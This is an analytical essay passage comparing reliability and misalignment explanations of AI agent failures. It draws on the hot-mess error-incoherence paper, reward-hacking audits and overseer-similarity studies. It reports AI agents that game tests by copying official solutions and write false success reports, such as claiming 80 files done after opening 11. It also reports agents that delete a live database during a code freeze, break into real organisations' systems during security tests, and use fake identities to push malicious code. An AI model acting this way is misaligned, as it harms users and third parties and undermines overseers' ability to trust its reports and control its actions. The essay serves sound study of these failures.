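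The group is probably right that the straight-line projection to perfect reliability in three years is too optimistic, but equal steps at a steady pace are still progress. If horizons keep doubling, the objection that capability will eventually make reliability redundant will hold first for short tasks and later for longer ones. A user with ten-minute jobs will stop worrying years before a user with ten-hour jobs.

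### How much to leave unattended

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. They argue that coding assistants became popular while they were still erratic because a programmer reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. For agents without that review, they propose minimum scores for consistency and safety, modeled on the certification of aircraft systems.

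A required consistency score would be a poor safeguard on its own, because the agent that got 12.9% of GAIA right would pass a threshold that GPT-5.5 failed. The group wants reliability figures reported alongside accuracy, which avoids this problem. A required discrimination score would be more useful to someone deciding which cases to hand to a human.

Test results also go out of date because the websites, databases and tools that an agent relies on keep changing, so the Princeton group wants companies to repeat the tests regularly. Pan and colleagues, who come to AI from reliability engineering, would require new tests of the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes. They also advise describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were untrusted.

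They also define success differently from most benchmarks. They count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or passes the case to a person. GAIA compares the agent's answer with the correct one and gives no credit for stopping, so an agent trained to score well on it has a reason to continue, just as a language model has a reason to guess. A benchmark that gave credit for asking for help at the right moment, and deducted it for asking needlessly, would reward agents for giving a warning while someone can still act on it.

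## Whether failures are random or systematic

Running an agent twice exposes a mistake only if the agent doesn't make it both times. Critics mostly picture mistakes of this kind, where a system handles a request well one day and botches it the next for no reason anyone can find. Alignment researchers worry more about a system that goes wrong the same way every time because it is pursuing something nobody wanted.

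Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that the alignment researchers' picture becomes less likely as machines improve. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

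That evidence is about impressions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, looked for the same pattern in language models' errors.

### One question, five models

The team borrowed a standard tool from statistics. Suppose someone puts the same question to a model many times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average:

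error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 as inconsistency accounts for more of the error. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. The paper's main results use a logarithmic version of error, but squared error gave similar results and is easier to calculate by hand.

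An answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is right, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is off by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2. A model that guesses evenly is wrong three times in four, so its average squared error is 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75, and the remaining 0.75 is variance.

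| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 75% of the time, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Right 75% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.83 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.99 |

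The model with the highest incoherence score in the table is also the most accurate. It gives only one wrong answer in a hundred, so its high score doesn't mean that it behaves erratically. On a single question this result is bound to happen, because the measure judges inconsistency partly by whether a wrong answer differs from the model's own right answers.

The model that is "otherwise B" makes the same mistake every time it fails. If B stands for cheating, this model cheats in the same way in a quarter of its runs, yet three-quarters of its error counts as incoherence.

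Incoherence measured over many questions can rise or fall as a model improves. If a model that always gave the same wrong answer to each of ten questions now always gets five of them right, its error has halved and its incoherence is still 0. If it instead improves by getting each of the ten right half the time, its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5, so a rise can be a sign of progress.

### What the experiments found

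In the summer of 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The models answered science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions on topics such as being switched off. They also repaired software in SWE-bench, where automatic tests check the result. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

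The paper's most robust finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from inconsistency. In one of the most extreme cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Models think longer about harder questions, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. The effect in the table can't easily explain the drop in consistency, because it depends on a difference in accuracy. It is still unclear whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have several answers that a long argument can support but only one that a short argument can.

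Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on MMLU questions that needed little reasoning and less consistent errors on those that needed the most, though the paper calls the second trend noisy.

Both results may have causes that have little to do with goals. A small model may get a hard question wrong in the same way every time, while a larger one sometimes gets it right, which moves it down the table. On easy questions, a large model may make few slips, so most of its remaining errors are on the few questions it always gets wrong. The answer key could be wrong on some of those questions, and the calculation assumes it has no mistakes.

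The experiment closest to the alignment researchers' worry used models built for the purpose:

1. An ordinary program searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function by taking small steps downhill. The team recorded 20,000 of its searches.
2. Small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, learned to imitate it. Each model received the current position as a string of digits and predicted the next step, also in digits.
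3. In the test, software added the predicted step to the position and gave the model the result, 2,048 times in a row.
4. The team did this from 4,096 starting points and compared where the model ended up with the true lowest point.

As models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. A skilled optimiser with the wrong target would show the opposite pattern, with end points tightly clustered in the wrong place. But every search in the training data headed for the right target, so the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

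In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI's steady pursuit of a goal it wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

### The dispute over the conclusion

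The blogger RobertM objected within weeks, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). One complaint was that the paper's early version called its measure simply "incoherence", which readers would take to mean that a model's behaviour is disorganised. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't coherently work against human interests. The definition also counts a broken program that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent.

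RobertM also thought the abstract overstated the results on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent errors only in the hardest group. RobertM dismissed the survey too, arguing that if it showed anything interesting, it was that coherence as people judge it is unrelated to the ability to do harm.

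A reply posted under the criticism on the team's behalf accepted some of it, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which the team presented at the ICLR conference, uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the conference website still has the old term. The blog post now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

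Critics kept the prediction about industrial accidents when they revised their warning, and a reasonable argument supports it. A long plan against people's wishes needs many steps that serve the same goal. If a model's unwanted behaviour changes from one run to the next, its copies will interfere with each other, and testers will probably see some of the behaviour.

A high score doesn't establish that the unwanted behaviour varies. The model that is "otherwise B" has a high score but only one way of going wrong. The measure also gives every question the same weight. A model might answer 10,000 four-option questions and get 9,999 of them right 95% of the time, with scattered errors. The last question asks whether to let its operators switch it off, and the model always gives the same wrong answer. Its error-incoherence is 0.965, and would be 0.967 if it always got that question right, so nobody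 could identify the crucial wrong answer from the score.

The paper acknowledges that bias has a meaning only where there is a known right answer, so its method works for exams and software tests but is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. It also acknowledges that the method would detect no bias in a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

The other limit is the training target itself. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

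bias = (gap between behaviour and training target) + (gap between training target and what people wanted).

More capable models should show less variance and a smaller gap between behaviour and training target. Neither improvement corrects a target that was wrong to begin with, so the team worries that wrong targets would come to cause most of the error where developers specify them badly. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful problem of this sort, and they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

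Their coding results could not have shown much of it anyway, because error on SWE-bench means failing the tests. An agent that passes by copying the official solution has made no error by this measure.

### Cheating that repeats

Studies of reward hacking find failures that look much more systematic, at least on particular tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but eventually did so in every run on a single task from another set. An average over all the tasks would have made the hacking on that task look like a rare lapse.

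Other models show the same dependence on the task. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of tasks about making low-level code run faster. That was the highest rate among its three models, and the lowest was 70.5%. A customer who had read only one of these results would have badly misjudged how Opus 4.5 behaves.

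The largest recent audit is Scale AI's *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 3,810 runs that had passed their benchmark's tests to see whether the agent had earned the pass. AI judges read each run and called it a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had used a specific trick, that it had chosen the trick knowingly, and that the trick bore on the grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges matched them on all 31.

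The comparison covers only tasks that both models in a pair passed, and it counts a task as a violation if any passing run on it was one. On the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 (12 of 49) to 73% for Claude Fable 5 (36 of 49). Fable 5 cheated on 11 of the 12 tasks where Opus 4.7 cheated, and on 25 more. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The most common violation was finding the official solution in the project's stored history.

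The cheating rates then fell sharply, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment. The test conditions differed, and some agents may have had less access to the solutions. The newer models also passed fewer of the tasks on which their predecessors had cheated, but this explains little of the drop for Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the older model cheated on 24 and the newer one on 4.

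In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks, three times each, in an environment with no internet connection and no solutions to find. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models differed in how often and how far they searched, but they used similar methods and rarely searched on easy problems. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers.

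The search for hard tasks had favoured ones that agents solve on some attempts and fail on others, so whether an agent succeeded was partly a matter of chance. But its failures were also partly systematic, because what it did when it got stuck was much more predictable.

Telling a model not to reward hack does not reliably stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints a METR test in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, but asking for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. This persistence fits Ryan Greenblatt's suspicion that training has taught models to try to appear successful.

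Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how o3 responds when what people want conflicts with what the grading program rewards. They found that o3 strongly favoured what the program rewards, and that this preference grew stronger during training. This is some evidence that the model consistently aims for the wrong thing, but preferring good marks is very different from planning to take over.

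Most of these rates come from tests, often ones with a loophole, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such behaviour. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of the sessions. Some of the studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, with one developer's models as the exception, while another found the opposite.

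Cheating can also make measurements of capability unreliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. When METR counted cheating as failure, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours. Excluding those runs raised it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

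METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because that suggested testers would notice worse tendencies too. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved far less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% cheating rate came three months later. That result is consistent with the model having stopped cheating or having learned to hide it from the judges, and another audit of passing runs would not be enough to tell which.

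### Different models, the same mistakes

Failures can also be systematic across models. If two models from different companies fail on the same questions, checking one model's answers against the other's doesn't help much.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure this. Simply counting agreement won't do, because accurate models agree often just by both being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. The researchers therefore use

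similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that agree completely. If the two 90% models agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions they would both fail on 55, where independent models would both fail on 10.

That is the older form of the measure. The paper's version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give each option. The researchers applied it to 130 openly available models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

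This matters most when one AI checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen 41%.

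The study tested models from early 2025 or before on multiple-choice questions, which are far from most real work. It also doesn't establish why the mistakes converge. Harder questions explained little of the convergence, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Models that learned from much the same text could easily pick up the same misconceptions, and nothing in the study suggests a shared goal.

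This is compatible with the hot-mess results, although one study finds errors becoming more alike across models and the other finds them becoming less consistent from run to run on hard questions. Models can share a systematic tendency towards the same wrong answer while varying randomly in whether they give it on a particular run. Suppose two models each give the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Each has an error-incoherence of 0.5, because its next answer is unpredictable, but their similarity on four-option questions is 0.25, well above chance.

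### What a vote can cure

Hägele and colleagues tested whether averaging answers would make o4-mini more consistent. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. For the model in the table that is right 75% of the time with scattered errors, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.417 to 0.042 and the total error from 0.5 to 0.125. The error of the model that always answers B would remain 2.

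Running a model many times and taking the most common answer works even when the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The most common of 101 answers will be right about 99% of the time. But if the other 60% all go to the same wrong answer, the most common answer will be right only about 2% of the time, and a single run would be much better.

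A vote among different models has the same weakness. Three models with 90% accuracy reach a correct majority on 97.2% of questions if their errors are independent, but on only 90% if they all fail on the same questions. In the second case, the user pays three times as much for the same accuracy. Choosing models whose errors differ may therefore be worth more than choosing the three with the highest leaderboard scores.

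An agent should issue a refund only once, but it could propose the refund five times and go ahead only if the proposals agree.

Systematic failures have to be fixed at their cause. Because they recur, an engineer can reproduce them and check whether a change has fixed them. Luo and colleagues did this for three benchmark tasks. In one, they closed the route an agent had used to reach protected material, then replayed the old run and confirmed that the route no longer worked. When they let agents try again from scratch, one attempt in seven found another copy of the material. After they removed that copy too, none of the new attempts reached the material, and one agent solved the task honestly.

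## Incidents that both camps claim as evidence

Engineers can replay a test run, but most accidents outside the laboratory happen once, to people who weren't running an experiment. Critics and alignment researchers can usually both find an explanation that fits.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it as he went. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty search results. It also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried and recovered it.

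The incident can be read as unreliability, in which case the agent lost track of an instruction during a long session and then fabricated an answer about recovery. It can also be read as misalignment, in which case the agent still had the instruction, since it could repeat it afterwards, and disobeyed it. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with made-up data, which closely resembles Ryan Greenblatt's complaint about agents that try to appear successful.

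The false statement about recovery fits the first reading better, because an agent that wanted to look successful had more reason to claim that nothing was missing. The "panic" is hardly evidence, because a language model asked to explain a deletion will write a plausible explanation, and panic is one a person might give.

Lemkin had only one run, but restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion could distinguish between the two readings. If repeating the code-freeze instruction prevented the deletion, the agent had probably lost track of its instructions. If it deleted data mainly when that would hide failed work, it was probably pursuing the wrong goal.

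Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases its agents work on from the live ones. That protects customers whichever camp's explanation is right. But the problem persisted in better models. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped the production database of the developer Bruno Lemos. The agent later wrote that it had run tests that deleted the data by mistake. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac to an agent he was running with fewer safety restrictions than normal. OpenAI acknowledged the problems and said it was working on them.

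### An agent that seemed lazy

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Nolan, Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become "lazy", in that it stopped reasoning early, avoided responsibility and took the easiest action instead of the best one.

Over that many sessions, the behaviour looked systematic rather than unlucky. It also looked like unwillingness, because the tool seemed able to do better. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns about dangerous AI, told Nolan that this kind of laziness is reward hacking.

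Anthropic blamed a range of programming issues, including a change meant to make the model more concise that had inadvertently made it do less. Such a change is easy to test by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. If the model is thorough again without the change, there is no need to suppose that it had become unwilling. But only Anthropic can run this test properly, because customers can't see or undo most of its changes.

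The ordinary cause doesn't entirely rule out misalignment. By the Codex paper's standard, a model that can do careful work but doesn't is misaligned, whatever the reason. Bengio also points out that developers want models to use little computing power, which conflicts with what users ask for. On that view, the tool was doing what its developer had pushed it towards rather than what its users wanted. But this is a mistake in a product setting, which is very different from a model having plans of its own.

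Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a case in the same Fortune article that is harder to explain away. A user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix what it could. It claimed that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Pressure to be brief might explain why it stopped at 11, but an agent that was only saving effort could have reported that it had checked 11 files.

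The false report is therefore the part worth testing. A developer could train agents on long jobs and give an honest partial report the same score as a finished job. If the false reports then mostly disappeared, that would mean the agents had been able to report accurately and had learned not to. If they continued, the agents might be losing track of what they had done.

### Break-ins during security tests

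In a common test of hacking ability, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice machine. To learn what the model can do, developers often turn off the safeguards that would normally block an attack.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. Meta and Google have also confirmed cases involving their models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

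In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) cite these events in support of the book's warning about superhuman AI. Moody (2026) replies in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, on Techdirt, that calling the agents rogue is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues.

Anthropic has held both views. In July it thought its incidents were closer to operational failures. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected, so they apparently attacked real companies believing that everything was part of the exercise. The company also wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained what had happened. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it later walked the letter back.

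In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew its earlier view and said it regretted relying so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It called the behaviour misaligned and identified biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when that could do harm). It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

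The company examined three incidents in depth by restarting the models partway through and changing what they saw.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What changed its behaviour in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | An unambiguous statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | It belonged to a sealed replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or permission to give up |
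| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company and part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Opus 4.7's behaviour comes closest to an honest mistake. The real company shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise, and the model almost never addressed whether that made the real company a fair target. But it did respond to relevant information, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised.

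The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded harmful software to a public library of code, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 was able to recognise the real internet, because when Anthropic showed fresh copies the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, however, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of cases.

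The model's answers also varied with their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but did not get conclusive results when it tried to read the model's internal state.

Critics can cite one of the experiments as evidence. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one turn in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. An instruction that works less than half as often after three turns is unreliable, and Lemkin's freeze may have failed in much the same way.

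The reruns start partway through a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, which a model may continue partly because it is copying the earlier text. Another Claude model invented the responses from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

A misconfigured set-up cannot explain a separate incident, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

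The finding of no concealment doesn't apply to that incident either. Arghire (2026) writes in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project. Deceiving a stranger to finish a task differs from hiding from the people who run the test, which alignment researchers fear most, but it still means that "reckless but open" describes only some of the cases.

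### Whether recklessness is a third kind of failure

Recklessness seems to fall between an error and a wrong goal. Criminal law has long recognised it, as with a reckless driver who doesn't aim at the pedestrian but knows that somebody might get hurt. METR (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI in its June progress report, which places incidents on two axes, deceptiveness and overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. The four Anthropic cases involve a lot of overreach and, on the company's account, little deception.

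A crude model makes the difference clearer. Suppose an agent carries on whenever

G > w × p × H,

where G is what it gains by continuing, *p* is the probability it gives to the target being real, H is the harm if it is, and *w* is how much weight the agent puts on harm to others. An agent that makes an honest error has *p* too low. A reckless agent has *w* too low. An agent with a wrong goal gets its G from something that nobody asked for.

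Anthropic's experiments can be read as attempts to change *p* and nothing else. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of reruns that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The share that went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%, though it should have fallen if the problem had been only a mistaken belief.

Whether the target was real did have some effect on the model's behavior, however. In reruns where Anthropic stated explicitly that the target was on the public internet, the model never carried out the upload by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing, which suggests that it was still trying to get the flag but would avoid a target it could not treat as simulated.

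But *p* was not independent of G. A model that interprets evidence in favour of finishing its task will tend to believe whatever lets it continue, so its mistake about the facts comes partly from its aim. The internal research model, for example, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, got the answer wrong, and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. It stopped when it recognised a company's name, but when Anthropic reran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

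That is more reassuring if the failures are random. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would probably stop within about 130 actions. If the tendency to continue persists throughout some runs, the model might never stop in those runs. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

A simple remedy worked for this model. When the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. An agent with a hidden purpose would have no obvious reason to quit, though one that had merely misunderstood its surroundings might not have noticed that it needed to.

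Recklessness should have its own name, mainly because it needs its own remedies, such as a way for the agent to give up and hard limits on what it can reach. It is still misalignment in Paul Christiano's sense, since the operator did not want strangers attacked. It also shares the most worrying property of a wrong goal, that skill makes it worse. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, most of them to get past obstacles. A less capable model would have got stuck early and done no harm.

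Even people worried about AI disagree about how much this matters in the long run. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives about a 90% chance that today's systems try to do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs, but argues that the remaining inputs could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to the post that most of the risk comes from systems with consistently unintended large-scale goals. If RohanS is right, alignment researchers need a way to foresee rare failures, which is what the critics have been asking for.

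Newer models seem less reckless. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training made these models more careful or they recognised a test. Resolving the disagreement would require observing the models in situations they take to be real.

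### Low risk for an uncomfortable reason

Anthropic's incidents did modest damage, and the company argues that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic damage. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) gives three reasons: the models probably lack strong covert abilities, unnoticed severe misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably catch much of what remains.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples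 withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR's review was fairly light, since it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

It helps to split the risk into factors:

risk = P(model tries) × P(it is able to, if it tries) × P(nothing stops it).

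If the middle factor is 1%, the risk can't exceed 1%, however little anyone knows about the other two. If the middle factor grows to 50%, the same ignorance allows a risk of up to 50%, though nothing about the model's aims or the safeguards has changed. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

For the critics, this means that the weakness they complain about helps keep people safe. In June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The same failings would hinder an agent with an unwanted goal. Skorburg argues that the gap between capability and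 reliability protects people from an AI takeover for now, but that the gap will eventually close.

METR's findings give alignment researchers some support, but not for the claim that alignment has succeeded. Nobody knows how long the reassurance will hold, either. METR's June tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access, again found catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought the models might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for that kind of risk.

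METR's doubt about the methods also matters to both groups because passing a weak assessment is little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an assessment passes 95% of safe models but also 80% of dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance of danger only to about 9%. If the assessment passed just 5% of dangerous models, a pass would lower it to about 0.6%. Critics say that users get no useful warning before a model fails, and METR complains that the developer may not get one either.

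There is good reason to take the doubt seriously. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was, and that it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within bounds and gave mixed signs of being simulated or real. One of its newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this kind of behaviour reliably. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests.

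In a March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Two months before that, an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a security test. This doesn't contradict what METR wrote about ordinary use, since the model was unfinished and being tested. But Anthropic already had the transcript, and nobody identified the incident until August.
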